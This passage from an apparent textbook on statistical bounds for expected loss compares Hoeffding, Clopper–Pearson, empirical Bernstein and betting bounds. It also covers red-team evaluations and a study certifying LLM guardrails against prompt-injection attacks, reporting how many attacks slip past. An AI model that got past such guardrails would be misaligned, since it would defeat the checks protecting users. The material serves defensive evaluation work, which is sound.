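The rule of three is useful in testing AI systems, where a developer may run a few hundred harmful prompts and see no harmful answer. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that 299 prompts without a harmful answer are enough to reject a harm rate of 1 percent with a 5 percent error rate, which agrees with the rule. A clean result gives little information about rarer harms. With 520 prompts, as in the widely used AdvBench benchmark, a clean result is 77 percent as likely at a harm rate of 0.1 percent as at 0.05 percent, so it hardly helps to decide between the two. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) also notes that demonstrating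 very small failure probabilities takes very many trials. For example, a limit of one in a million requires about 3 million trials without a failure.

This bound relies on losses being numbers, which can be put in order. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, consider the chance that an AI system's next output contains a *kind* of failure that has not appeared in testing. If there are enough kinds of failure, each of them rare, this chance can stay close to 1 even after many tests, so no formula that depends only on the number of tests, n, can give a useful limit. Their bound therefore uses the record of when new kinds appeared, and it remains valid if the developer checks it after every test and stops once it is low enough. The problem is simpler for numerical losses because a new loss may differ from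 every earlier one without being the largest. By symmetry, the chance that the next loss is larger than all of the previous n is at most 1/(n + 1).

All these methods limit how often large losses occur, but not how large they can be. The 0.03 percent of documents that may lie above 6 bits could have losses of 7 bits or 7 million bits. Compared with losses of exactly 6 bits on those documents, losses of 7 bits would add 0.0003 bits to the population loss, and losses of 7 million bits would add about 2,100. To bound the mean using the frequency of large losses, the developer has to know an upper limit b on the loss.

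### Splitting the data and clipping the loss

With a known b, a valid bound can still make use of the fact that large losses are rare. The developer picks a threshold m and treats the loss below and above it separately. As with clipping earlier, any loss is the sum of its clipped value and its excess over m. The excess is zero unless the loss exceeds m, and it is never more than b − m. Therefore

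L ≤ E[min(ℓ, m)] + (b − m) × P(ℓ > m).

Hoeffding's inequality bounds the first term, with a range of m − a instead of b − a. Bounding the second term requires an upper bound on a probability, which the rule of three gives if no observed loss exceeds m. Each bound gets half of δ, as in a two-sided bound.

The threshold must not depend on the losses that the developer uses for these two bounds. A simple way to ensure this is to choose m from one part of the validation set and calculate the bounds on the rest:

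1. Put 1,000 randomly chosen documents aside, and choose m after looking at their losses. Suppose their largest loss is 6 bits, and the developer sets m = 6.
2. Clip the other 9,000 losses at 6 bits and bound their expected value. With a failure probability of 0.025, the margin is 5.986 × √(ln 40/18,000) = 0.0857 bits.
3. Count how many of the 9,000 losses exceed 6 bits. If none do, the probability of exceeding 6 bits is at most 1 − 0.025^(1/9,000), or 0.00041, again with a failure probability of 0.025.
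4. Multiply this probability by b − m, which is 16.26 bits. The result is 0.0067 bits.

The total margin is about 0.092 bits. If the average of the 9,000 losses is also 3.0, the upper bound is 3.092 bits per token. The margin is about a third of Hoeffding's, at the same δ and with no new assumption. It is only 0.031 bits larger than the shortcut's margin, and the shortcut doesn't provide a guarantee.

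The method still works if some losses exceed m. If one of the 9,000 losses exceeded 6 bits, the developer would use the Clopper–Pearson bound for one event in 9,000 trials, and the second part of the margin would rise from 0.0067 to about 0.010 bits. A much lower threshold would be a mistake, however. If the losses were roughly normally distributed, around 200 of the 9,000 would exceed 4 bits. The second part would then be nearly 0.5 bits, because the bound is calculated as if each of those documents could have a loss of 22.26 bits.

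Splitting δ equally is convenient but does not give the smallest margin here. If the developer decided in advance to allow 0.01 for the count and 0.04 for the clipped average, the margin would fall to 0.088 bits. The developer could also choose m from other documents, such as those used during training, instead of splitting the validation set. With m = 6 and all 10,000 documents available, equal shares would give a margin of 0.087 bits.

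A valid bound can also use the largest observed loss, M, without holding any documents back, provided that it includes a term for documents with losses above M. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the expected loss of documents below M, and the rule of three bounds the fraction q above it. With δ/2 for each, the first bound is 3.081 bits and q is at most 0.00037. Putting both into the equation for L, and assigning the highest possible loss to documents above M, gives an upper bound of 3.088 bits. The lower limit can safely be replaced with the smallest observed loss, which reduces the bound to 3.075 bits.

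### How the upper limit enters

In Hoeffding's margin, b is divided by √n. In the margin above, b appears only in the term

(b − m) × (1 − (δ/2)^(1/n′)) ≈ (b − m) × ln(2/δ)/n′,

where n′ is the number of documents left after choosing the threshold. Here b is divided by n′ itself. Four times as many documents would halve the part of the margin that comes from the clipped losses, but would reduce the part that comes from b to a quarter. The advantage over Hoeffding's inequality therefore grows as the upper limit rises. For the developer's 10,000 documents, with m = 6 and no loss above it among the 9,000, the margins in bits would be:

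| Upper limit | Hoeffding | Split and clip |
|---|---|---|
| 22.26 | 0.272 | 0.092 |
| 100 | 1.22 | 0.124 |
| 1,000 | 12.2 | 0.493 |
| 10,000 | 122 | 4.18 |

For the smoothed model, most of the remaining margin comes from the clipped losses. This part is proportional to their range, about 6 bits, although their standard deviation is only 0.5 bits. A bound that uses the sample variance, such as an empirical Bernstein bound, can reduce this part and also divides the range by n. Gaffke's bound is tighter than either version of the repair, with a margin of 0.011 bits. Splitting and clipping is attractive mainly because the proof takes a few lines and shows how much of the margin is due to unobserved losses.

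No valid method can remove that part completely. Suppose the loss lies between 0 and b, and all n observed losses are 0. Any fixed formula must then return at least b × (1 − δ^(1/n)), or about 3b/n at δ = 0.05. If it returned less, we could choose a probability p slightly below 1 − δ^(1/n) for which pb was still above the returned value. If the loss equals b with probability p and 0 otherwise, the population loss is pb, and the formula fails on every sample of zeros. Such a sample occurs with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is more than δ, so the formula would not be valid. Gaffke's bound returns exactly b × (1 − δ^(1/n)) here, so it is as tight as a valid bound can be on a sample of zeros.

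After 10,000 days without a false alarm or a missed fire, no valid upper bound on the fire alarm's expected loss at δ = 0.05 can be lower than about 900 kroner a day, because the record is compatible with missing a fire on 3 days in 10,000. If the record does include false alarms, the natural clipping threshold is their cost of 2,000 kroner. The developer can choose it without data because the loss takes only three values. Clipping there gives a margin of about 1,130 kroner, all but 27 of which is an allowance for missed fires. Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 36,700 kroner, and the shortcut gives 24.

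## Sharper bounds for a known range

Hoeffding's margin is wide enough for the worst distribution within the range, but the validation losses usually show that the population is far from that worst case. Several other bounds make the same assumptions, including the known limits a and b, but give smaller margins when the losses are favorable. Zero-one loss is the simplest case because its distribution has only one unknown, the error rate.

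### Counting errors

With a zero-one loss, the number of errors on n validation examples follows a binomial distribution. For any candidate error rate p, we can therefore calculate the exact probability of seeing k or fewer errors. The Clopper–Pearson bound, which the statisticians C. J. Clopper and E. S. Pearson published in 1934, is the value of p that makes this probability equal to δ:

P(Binomial(n, p) ≤ k) = δ.

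Suppose a classifier makes one error on 20 examples. If its error rate were 10 percent, it would make at most one error 39 percent of the time. That probability falls to 6.9 percent at an error rate of 20 percent and to 5 percent at 21.6 percent, so the upper bound on the error rate at δ = 0.05 is 21.6 percent. Hoeffding's inequality gives 32.4 percent.

The bound is valid because the probability of k or fewer errors falls as p rises. The bound is therefore below the true error rate only if the observed count is so low that, at the true rate, the probability of a count that low or lower is less than δ. The total probability of all such counts is also less than δ. Coverage is usually a little above 1 − δ because counts are whole numbers.

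A slightly looser bound comes from the exponential method behind Hoeffding's inequality. For a zero-one loss we don't need Hoeffding's lemma, because we know the expectation exactly: E[exp(−λℓ)] = 1 − L + L exp(−λ). Markov's inequality with the best λ then gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

kl(L̂, L) ≤ ln(1/δ)/n whenever L̂ is below L,

where

kl(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

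The function kl measures how far apart two error rates are and is zero only when they are equal. The upper bound is the largest p that satisfies the inequality. A computer can find this p by repeatedly halving an interval.

Hoeffding's 1963 paper already contained this version. The familiar formula follows from it because kl(q, p) is always at least 2(p − q)², so the kl bound is never looser. The two bounds nearly agree for error rates around one half and differ most near zero. Seldin gives an approximation that explains this, in which the kl margin is at most √(2L̂ ln(1/δ)/n) + 2 ln(1/δ)/n. When L̂ is close to zero, the square root nearly vanishes, leaving a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

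With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the upper bounds on the error rate are:

| Errors | Clopper–Pearson | kl | Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03% | 0.03% | 1.22% |
| 100 | 1.18% | 1.26% | 2.22% |
| 1,000 | 10.51% | 10.75% | 11.22% |
| 5,000 | 50.83% | 51.22% | 51.22% |

Seldin, citing Langford, describes the exact binomial calculation as a minor improvement over kl. With 100 errors the gain is only 0.08 percentage points, but that is almost a third of the kl margin, and standard statistical software does the calculation instantly. Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, recommend always using the exact result for a zero-one loss.

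### Guardrails for language models

*Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) applies the Clopper–Pearson bound to guardrails, which are filters that block or allow the inputs and outputs of an AI system. The paper's guardrails are general-purpose language models that follow a written instruction, the system prompt. The loss on an attack is 1 if the guardrail allows it and 0 if the guardrail blocks it, so n is the number of attacks in the held-out data.

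One of their methods generates 20 candidate prompts from training data and computes an upper bound on each prompt's missed-attack rate from separate data. It keeps the prompts whose bounds are below a target and picks the one that lets through the largest amount of harmless traffic. Because the method considers 20 prompts, it allots each bound one twentieth of the total failure probability of 0.10.

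The choice of bound matters a great deal at this scale. On the Deepset dataset, which had 149 attacks for certification, a prompt can miss up to five and still meet a target of 10 percent by the Clopper–Pearson bound. Hoeffding's margin would be 13.3 percentage points, so no prompt could meet the target, even with no misses. For the larger BIPIA dataset, with 903 attacks, the highest acceptable miss rate would be just over 7 percent by Clopper–Pearson and 4.6 percent by Hoeffding. Jawad and colleagues also prove that the Clopper–Pearson bound never exceeds Hoeffding's. The binomial probability of k or fewer errors falls as the error rate p rises. This probability is exactly δ at the Clopper–Pearson bound and at most δ at Hoeffding's, so Hoeffding's bound must be at least as high.

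They tested two models on two datasets of prompt injections (text that tries to override the guardrail's or system's instructions), with target missed-attack rates of 10, 20 and 30 percent. The method found no acceptable prompt in four of the twelve settings. A second method, which keeps rewriting prompts and gets only restricted feedback from the certification data, found one in all twelve. Every prompt that either method accepted met its target on a further test set.

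One test set per setting gives little evidence about a failure probability, so Jawad and colleagues also redrew the BIPIA splits 50 times and reran the second method. It accepted a prompt in 49 runs at the 20 percent target and in all 50 at the 30 percent target. None of these 99 prompts exceeded its target on the test data, while the guarantee requires only 90 percent to stay within it. But this was a weak test of the bound, because the 50 splits came from one pool of examples and so overlapped, and the average missed-attack rates were 9 and 15 percent, well below the targets. Prompts chosen for stricter targets also blocked more harmless inputs. With one of the models, the BIPIA prompt for the 10 percent target let through only 58 percent of them, compared with 86 percent at the 30 percent target.

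### Losses between the limits

The kl bound also holds for losses that take values between a and b, once they are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. As in Hoeffding's lemma, a loss that takes only the two extreme values is the worst case, so a bound for that loss also holds for the others. In the running example, the rescaled average is 0.134 and the kl bound is 3.189 bits, compared with 3.272 from Hoeffding's inequality.

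The binomial calculation carries over with an extra factor. Bentkus proved that the probability of a low average is at most e, or about 2.72, times the corresponding binomial probability. Bates and colleagues combine this result with the kl inequality in what they call the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound, which is 3.163 bits for the developer.

These improvements are modest because both bounds still allow a population in which about 13 percent of documents have the highest possible loss and the rest have the lowest. Such a population has the same mean as the developer's sample, 3.0 bits, but its standard deviation is 7.6 bits, while the sample's is 0.5.

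If a loss takes only a few values, we can split it into zero-one losses. Seldin calls the resulting bound the split-kl inequality. In the fire alarm example, each day's loss is 2,000 kroner if there is any error, plus a further 2,998,000 if the error is a missed fire. Suppose there are 100 false alarms and no missed fires in 10,000 days. With δ/2 for each part, and Clopper–Pearson in place of kl, the margin is about 4 kroner for errors of any kind and 1,106 kroner for missed fires. Clipping at 2,000 kroner and applying Hoeffding's inequality gave 27 and 1,106. The margin for missed fires is the same because it is close to the smallest a valid bound can have. Splitting works less well for losses with many values, since δ has to cover more separate bounds.

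### Bernstein's inequality

Bernstein's inequality replaces the largest possible standard deviation with the actual one. The proof follows Hoeffding's, except that it bounds E[exp(λY)] in a different way, where Y = L − ℓ is the shortfall on one example. Y has mean zero and variance σ², and it can't exceed b − a, which we call c. The exponential has the series

exp(λY) = 1 + λY + λ²Y²/2 + λ³Y³/6 + …

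For a positive Y and λ below 3/c, each term after λ²Y²/2 is at most λc/3 times the one before it. The terms from λ²Y²/2 onwards therefore add up to at most λ²Y²/2 divided by 1 − λc/3. For a negative Y, the exponential is below 1 + λY + λ²Y²/2, so the same limit holds. Taking expectations removes λY, because its mean is zero, and turns Y² into σ²:

E[exp(λY)] ≤ 1 + λ²σ²/(2(1 − λc/3)) ≤ exp(λ²σ²/(2(1 − λc/3))).

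Hoeffding's lemma has (b − a)²/4 where this result has σ². The divisor 1 − λc/3 is the price of the change. It allows for rare, extreme values, whose influence on the exponential grows with λ. Multiplying over the n examples, applying Markov's inequality and choosing the best λ gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

L ≤ L̂ + σ√(2 ln(1/δ)/n) + (b − a) ln(1/δ)/(3n).

If the developer knew that σ was 0.5 bits, the margin would be 0.0122 + 0.0022 = 0.0145 bits. The range has little effect on this margin because the formula divides it by n instead of √n.

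In this proof, c only needs to limit how far a loss can fall *below* the mean. Very high losses affect the bound only through σ. The developer doesn't know σ, but if they did, they would not need an upper limit on the loss, as with the median-of-means and Catoni's estimator.

### Estimating the variance

Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, replaced σ with the sample standard deviation s. Their *empirical Bernstein* bound is

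L ≤ L̂ + s√(2 ln(2/δ)/n) + 7(b − a) ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)).

The proof needs a limit on how much s can understate σ. Maurer and Pontil show that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

σ ≤ s + (b − a)√(2 ln(1/δ)/(n − 1)).

They give half of δ to this inequality and half to Bernstein's, which is why the formula contains 2/δ. Substituting the limit on σ into Bernstein's inequality adds about 2(b − a) ln(2/δ)/n to the margin. Bernstein's inequality already contains (b − a) ln(2/δ)/(3n), so the total factor is 7/3, and six sevenths of the range term comes from having to estimate the variance.

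For the developer, the limit on σ is 0.5 + 0.60 = 1.10 bits. The term containing s is 0.014 bits and the term containing the range is 0.019 bits, so the margin is 0.033 bits and the upper bound is 3.033 bits. This margin is about an eighth of Hoeffding's and a little over a third of the 0.087 bits from clipping at 6 bits, with the same guarantee.

### When Hoeffding's margin is shorter

At δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality gives a smaller margin than the empirical Bernstein bound if there are 51 or fewer examples, even if all the losses are identical, because the range term of the empirical Bernstein margin alone exceeds Hoeffding's margin. With losses as concentrated as the developer's, the empirical Bernstein margin becomes the smaller one at 57 documents.

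Hoeffding's inequality can also give the shorter margin for any number of examples if the losses are concentrated at both limits. The standard deviation is then close to half the range, which Hoeffding's inequality already assumes, so estimating it only widens the margin. For large n, the empirical Bernstein margin is shorter only if s is below about 0.45 times the range. A zero-one loss with an error rate between 28 and 72 percent doesn't meet this condition. The Clopper–Pearson bound is better than both for a zero-one loss, so the comparison matters mainly for losses such as a score from 0 to 10 that is nearly always 0 or 10.

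### A sample with no variance

A sample that misses a rare large loss can have a sample variance of zero. If the loss lies between 0 and b and all n validation losses are 0, the term containing s in the empirical Bernstein margin vanishes. The remaining term accounts for the missed loss only because it uses the true range b. At δ = 0.05 it is about 8.6b/n, which is more than the 3b/n that every valid bound needs on such a sample.

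After 10,000 days without an alarm or a fire, the empirical Bernstein bound on the fire alarm's expected loss is about 2,580 kroner a day, while the minimum is about 900. The 100 false alarms of the earlier example would add only 5 kroner to the margin, because the sample variance would reflect the false alarms but not the missed fires. So for this loss, splitting gives a much better bound than estimating the variance.

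Using the observed range is even riskier in the empirical Bernstein formula than in Hoeffding's. In the earlier example of an unsmoothed model, rare documents with very high losses raise the population loss to 3.02 bits. On a sample that misses them, Hoeffding's formula with the observed range gives 3.061 bits, which is still above the population loss, but the empirical Bernstein formula gives 3.018, which is below it. Hoeffding's bound held only because its margin was much wider than necessary, and a sharper formula has a smaller margin.

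### Betting against a candidate mean

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas construct bounds from an imaginary game. To test whether the population loss could be as high as θ, the evaluator starts with a wealth of 1 and bets, one example at a time, that the losses will be lower than θ. After a loss ℓ, the wealth is multiplied by

1 + λ(θ − ℓ),

where λ is the stake. The evaluator may change the stake between rounds, but has to set it before seeing the next loss.

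This factor has an expected value of 1 if the population loss is exactly θ, which makes the game fair, and at most 1 if the loss is higher. In both cases the expected wealth at the end is at most 1, so by Markov's inequality the wealth reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ. If it does reach 1/δ, the evaluator can reject θ. The upper bound is the lowest candidate that the evaluator rejects.

For example, suppose the loss lies between 0 and 1, δ is 0.2 and the stake is always 2. The evaluator rejects a candidate once the wealth reaches 1/0.2 = 5. With losses of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, the game goes as follows:

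| Loss | Factor for θ = 0.6 | Wealth | Factor for θ = 0.5 | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.0 | 2.00 | 1.8 | 1.80 |
| 0.3 | 1.6 | 3.20 | 1.4 | 2.52 |
| 0.2 | 1.8 | 5.76 | 1.6 | 4.03 |

The evaluator rejects 0.6 but not 0.5. The upper bound is about 0.56, the candidate for which the wealth reaches exactly 5. Hoeffding's inequality gives 0.72 for the same losses.

Markov's inequality requires that the wealth is never negative, and guaranteeing this requires an upper limit on the loss. If the last loss had been 1, the factor for θ = 0.6 would have been 0.2, and the wealth would have fallen to 0.64. The largest possible stake is 1/(b − θ), here 2.5, because a loss of 1 would then reduce the wealth to zero. If losses of 3 were possible, a stake of 2 would give a factor of −3.8. Two such losses in a row would multiply the wealth by 14.4, and the evaluator would conclude from these large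 losses that the population loss was *below* 0.6.

A bet for an upper bound on the expected loss doesn't need a lower limit on the loss, because very low losses only increase the evaluator's wealth. For a lower bound, the evaluator bets the other way and needs a lower limit but no upper limit. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas combine the two bets into an interval, which uses both limits.

Any stakes within the limit give a valid bound, but good stakes give a tighter one. For losses rescaled to run from 0 to 1, Bates and colleagues use a stake of

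√(2 ln(1/δ)/(n × estimated variance)), or 1 if that is smaller.

They estimate the variance from earlier losses only, starting from a guess of 1/4. When the losses vary little, the stakes rise and the wealth grows faster. A poor early estimate leads to poor stakes, but the bound is still valid, so unlike Maurer and Pontil, they do not need to set aside part of δ for estimating the variance.

If the developer's documents come in random order, this method gives an upper bound of about 3.012 bits. Doubling the range would raise the margin only from 0.012 to about 0.016 bits. For the fire alarm's 10,000 days without an alarm, the method gives a bound of about 920 kroner, close to the minimum of 900. The result depends slightly on the order of the losses, so the evaluator should fix one order in advance. The evaluator may reject a candidate as soon as the wealth reaches 1/δ, which makes betting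 useful for validation sets that grow over time.

For a zero-one loss, betting has no such advantage. Even with the best fixed stake in hindsight, an evaluator could earn at most exp(n kl(L̂, θ)), which equals 1/δ when θ is at the kl bound.

### Comparisons between the bounds

The upper bounds for the language model, and for a classifier with 100 errors on 10,000 examples, are:

| Bound | Language model, bits per token | Classifier, error rate |
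|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 3.272 | 2.22% |
| kl | 3.189 | 1.26% |
| Hoeffding–Bentkus | 3.163 | 1.23% |
| Empirical Bernstein | 3.033 | 1.36% |
| Betting | 3.012 | 1.27% |
| Gaffke | 3.011 | 1.18% |

Gaffke's bound, which equals Clopper–Pearson for the classifier, is the best in both columns. Most published comparisons omit it because they predate the proof that it is valid.

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas illustrate their method with draws from a distribution on [0, 1] with mean 0.25 and standard deviation about 0.07. Their 95 percent betting intervals were narrower than both the Hoeffding and the empirical Bernstein intervals. The example favors any method that adapts to the variance. With 1,000 draws, the two-sided margins are 0.043 for Hoeffding, 0.017 for Maurer and Pontil, and 0.004 for the normal approximation, so the first two bounds left a lot of room for improvement.

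Bates and colleagues ran a broader test. They studied models that return a set of answers, such as all the diagnoses a doctor should consider, and needed an upper bound on the expected loss to decide how large the sets should be. They simulated zero-one losses and losses spread between 0 and 1, with means of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 and sample sizes from 100 to 10,000, and repeated each setting a million times. At δ = 0.1, the betting bound was the tightest for all the spread-out losses and about equal to Hoeffding–Bentkus for zero-one losses. The normal approximation often fell short of its nominal coverage when the mean was small. Bates and colleagues recommend the betting bound for any bounded loss that is not zero-one.

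Shekhar and Ramdas (2023) give a theoretical explanation for these results in *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means*. They compare the widths of the 95 percent intervals when n is very large. For a range of 1, the margin on each side, multiplied by √n, is 1.36 for Hoeffding, 2.96σ for Maurer and Pontil, and 2.72σ for Bernstein's inequality with a known variance. They prove that the margin for betting is at least as small as the one for Bernstein's inequality, even though betting doesn't require knowing the variance.

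They also derive a minimum width for any valid interval, based on how hard it is to tell the true distribution apart from others on [0, 1] with different means. Betting comes within a factor of two of this minimum, apart from a term that grows with the logarithm of n, but a factor of two is not negligible. The corresponding figure for the normal approximation, and so for Gaffke's interval, is 1.96σ.

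Gorriz (2026), in *When Is Accuracy Evidence?*, compares Hoeffding's inequality with a Bernstein-type formula for simple classifiers on simulated data. Some of the bounds use held-out data, from five-fold cross-validation: the data are divided into five parts, and a model trained on four of them is tested on the fifth, for each part in turn. With 200 examples and δ = 0.05, the average bounds over 30 runs, at five levels of difficulty, were:

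| True error rate | Hoeffding | Bernstein-type |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0% | 8.7% | 1.0% |
| 14.0% | 21.7% | 19.9% |
| 36.6% | 45.2% | 45.8% |
| 40.2% | 50.5% | 51.3% |
| 50.0% | 59.3% | 60.3% |

As expected, Hoeffding's inequality gives the tighter bound once the error rate is high. But the variance-based formula has ln(1/δ) and a factor of 2/3 where Maurer and Pontil's has ln(2/δ) and 7/3, and it can't be valid in general. With no errors on 200 examples it gives 1.0 percent, while any valid bound must give at least 1.5 percent. With Maurer and Pontil's constants, the bound at a true error rate of 14 percent would be about 24 percent, and the variance-based bound would be tighter than Hoeffding's only on the easiest problem. Thirty runs are also too few to check a 5 percent failure rate, and the five models in cross-validation share most of their training data, so their results are not independent.

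Gorriz also applies the same formulas to training errors, training and testing each classifier on all the examples. These bounds were often slightly lower. For the hardest problem, they averaged 55.5 percent for Hoeffding and 56.5 percent for the Bernstein-type formula. Gorriz acknowledges that both inequalities require a model fixed in advance, so they carry no automatic guarantee here, however well they performed in the simulations. A version of Hoeffding's inequality that covers every linear classifier at once is valid for training errors. In a separate experiment with a true error rate of about 22 percent, its bound was 100 percent for samples of up to 200 examples and 44 percent for 5,000, compared with 23.9 percent for the ordinary Hoeffding bound from held-out data at 5,000.

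## How the size of the validation set drives the margin

Most of the margins so far assume 10,000 examples. A developer who has not yet collected a validation set can solve Hoeffding's formula for n instead, and find how many examples a given margin requires. For a margin of ε,

n = (b − a)² ln(1/δ)/(2ε²).

At δ = 0.05, a zero-one loss requires about 15,000 examples for a margin of 0.01. The loss of the smoothed language model in the running example has a range of 22.25 bits, so it requires about 74,000 documents for a margin of 0.1 bits and about 297,000 for 0.05 bits.

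Halving ε or doubling the range quadruples n, since the formula squares both. Reducing the failure probability δ increases n much less. Dividing δ by ten adds 2.3 to ln(1/δ), which adds about 11,500 examples for the zero-one loss at a margin of 0.01. A δ of one in a million requires about 69,000 examples, less than five times as many as a δ of 0.05. Dive into Deep Learning sets an exercise with a margin of 0.0001 and a confidence of more than 99.9 percent, for which this formula gives about 345 million examples. Compared with the 15,000 above, the smaller δ multiplies the number of examples by only 2.3, while the smaller margin multiplies it by 10,000.

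According to the same textbook, many popular benchmarks have about 10,000 test examples, while researchers publish thousands of papers a year in which they emphasize improvements in error rate of 0.01 or less. With 10,000 examples and a total δ of 0.05, separate Hoeffding bounds on two classifiers can establish that one is better only if their measured error rates differ by more than 2.7 percentage points. It is better to compute the difference between their losses on each example and bound the mean of those differences. Each difference lies between −1 and 1, but it is zero wherever both classifiers are right or both are wrong. If they disagree on 5 percent of the examples, the empirical Bernstein margin for the mean difference is about 0.8 points.

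### When the range stops mattering

The empirical Bernstein margin has one term that contains the sample standard deviation s and another that contains the range. If the standard deviation stays at 0.5 bits, the margins in the running example are as follows, in bits:

| Documents | Hoeffding | Empirical Bernstein | Part from s | Part from the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.723 | 2.070 | 0.136 | 1.934 |
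| 1,000 | 0.861 | 0.235 | 0.043 | 0.192 |
| 10,000 | 0.272 | 0.033 | 0.014 | 0.019 |
| 100,000 | 0.086 | 0.0062 | 0.0043 | 0.0019 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of documents, n, divides Hoeffding's margin by √10, or about 3.2. It divides the empirical Bernstein margin by 8.8 the first time, 7.2 the second and 5.3 the third. When n is small, nearly all of the empirical Bernstein margin is an allowance for rare, large losses that the sample may have missed. This allowance shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The ordinary sampling error of the average shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/√n, so it eventually makes up most of the margin.

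The two parts are equal when

n = (49/18) × ((b − a)/s)² × ln(2/δ),

which is about 20,000 documents for the developer. Doubling the range would nearly double the margin at 100 documents, but would increase it by only about 31 percent at 100,000.

This bound requires about 2,600 documents for a margin of 0.1 bits and about 5,900 for a margin of 0.05 bits, while Hoeffding's inequality requires 74,000 and 297,000. The developer has to guess s to plan the sample size, but a bad guess affects only the width of the bound. If s turned out to be 1 bit instead of 0.5, the 2,600 documents would still give a valid margin of 0.127 bits.

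### Why no method can beat 1/√n everywhere

For some distributions, no valid method can have a margin that shrinks faster than 1/√n. To see why, suppose classifiers A and B have error rates of 50 percent and 50.82 percent, and the validation set has 10,000 examples. A method that is valid at δ = 0.05 can give B an upper bound below 50.82 percent on at most 5 percent of validation sets of this size.

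The same method cannot give A a bound below 50.82 percent on more than half of samples. If it did, we could tell the classifiers apart by checking whether the bound fell below 50.82 percent, which would happen more than half the time for A and at most 5 percent of the time for B. No test can separate them that well. By a classical result of Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, the best test counts errors. A makes 5,000 errors on average and B makes 5,082, and both counts have a standard deviation of about 50. To accept half of A's samples, the test has to accept counts of up to 5,000, and B produces such a count about 5 percent of the time.

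So no valid method can give A a margin below 0.82 percentage points on more than about half of samples. With n examples, this limit is about 0.82/√n. Hoeffding's margin is 1.22/√n, so even the best method could shorten it by only about a third for this classifier. For a loss with a range of 22.25 bits, the same argument gives a limit of 0.18 bits at n = 10,000. Gaffke's margin of 0.011 bits for the developer doesn't contradict this, because the limit is derived from losses split evenly between 0.01 and 22.26 bits, and the developer's losses are distributed very differently.

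Shekhar and Ramdas derived their minimum interval width from a more general version of this argument. Let P be the true distribution, and suppose that a method's 95 percent intervals are never wider than w on samples from P. Let Q be another distribution whose mean is more than w higher. An interval that contains P's mean is too short to contain Q's as well. Checking whether the interval contains Q's mean therefore tells the two distributions apart, with at most a 5 percent chance of error in either case.

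This is possible only if P and Q differ enough. Shekhar and Ramdas measure the difference by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average, over draws from P, of the logarithm of the ratio of the draw's probability under P to its probability under Q. They show that this divergence must be at least 2.65/n at δ = 0.05. If P has standard deviation σ and w is small, the closest such Q has a divergence of about w²/(2σ²), so w must be at least about 2.3σ/√n. For the developer, this minimum is 0.0115 bits from end to end, compared with 0.0196 for the two-sided normal approximation. The rate is therefore 1/√n for any fixed distribution with nonzero standard deviation, once n is large enough.

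### Losses close to the lower limit

The margin can shrink as fast as 1/n if nearly all losses are at or near the lower limit. By the rule of three, ruling out an error rate of p takes about 3/p examples if the classifier makes no errors on them. Near an error rate of one half, ruling out a difference of p takes a number of examples proportional to 1/p², because we have to detect the difference against the random variation in thousands of errors, whereas a single error is enough to show that a classifier is not perfect.

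The exact binomial bound requires 299 examples to show that an error rate is below 1 percent at δ = 0.05 if there are no errors, or 473 if there is one. Hoeffding's inequality requires about 15,000 even with no errors. To show that the rate is below 0.1 percent, again with no errors, the binomial bound requires 2,995 examples and Hoeffding's inequality about 1.5 million. If a classifier errs on 0.5 percent of the examples, the kl bound requires about 1,900 examples to show that its error rate is below 1 percent, and Hoeffding's inequality requires about 60,000.

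Losses that can take any value between a and b behave similarly. If the mean L is close to a, losses far above it must be rare, and the variance is at most (L − a)(b − L). When L − a is no larger than (b − a)/n, the standard deviation is at most (b − a)/√n, so the sampling error, which is the standard deviation divided by √n, is at most (b − a)/n. Maurer and Pontil give the extreme case, in which the variance is zero and a Bernstein-type margin shrinks as 1/n while Hoeffding's still shrinks as 1/√n. Language models cannot reach this case under the logarithmic loss, because nobody can predict every next word of ordinary text with near certainty.

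### Counting documents or tokens

If the developer's documents contain 1,000 tokens each, the validation set has 10 million tokens. Using this number as the sample size in Hoeffding's formula would reduce the margin from 0.272 to 0.0086 bits. But tokens in the same document share a subject, an author and a style, so their losses tend to be high or low together.

The error is clearer with longer documents. Suppose each document had 10,000 tokens and the document losses still had a standard deviation of 0.5 bits. The formula would give a margin of 0.0027 bits for 100 million tokens. But the average of 10,000 document losses has a standard error of 0.005 bits, regardless of their length. The margin would be about half a standard error, and the bound would fail on about 29 percent of samples instead of 5 percent. The extra tokens add detail about the same 10,000 documents but no information about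 others.

A developer who can score only a limited number of tokens should therefore use more documents and fewer tokens from each. The average loss on 100 randomly chosen tokens, each predicted from all the text before it, is an unbiased estimate of a document's loss and lies within the same range. Scoring 100 such tokens in each of 100,000 documents would still require 10 million token losses, but Hoeffding's margin would be 0.086 bits.

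Some data do not divide into independent documents. In *Hold-out Estimates of Prediction Models for Markov Processes*, Garnier, Langhendries and Rynkiewicz (2022) derive bounds for time series in which the future depends only on a fixed number of recent observations. They train a model on the earlier part of a series and validate it on the later part. Their Hoeffding-type bound replaces n with n divided by nine times the *mixing time*, which is roughly how long the process takes to become nearly independent of its starting point.

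Suppose a validation set covers a year of hourly forecasts, the loss is between 0 and 1, and the mixing time is one day. The bound also requires a gap between training and validation data, and a gap of 183 hours contributes at most 0.01 to δ. The margin is then 20 percentage points, about what 40 independent observations would give, compared with 1.3 if all 8,760 hours were independent. Calculating the margin also requires knowing the mixing time, which has no obvious value for text, since a word can depend on anything earlier in the document.

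### Azuma's inequality

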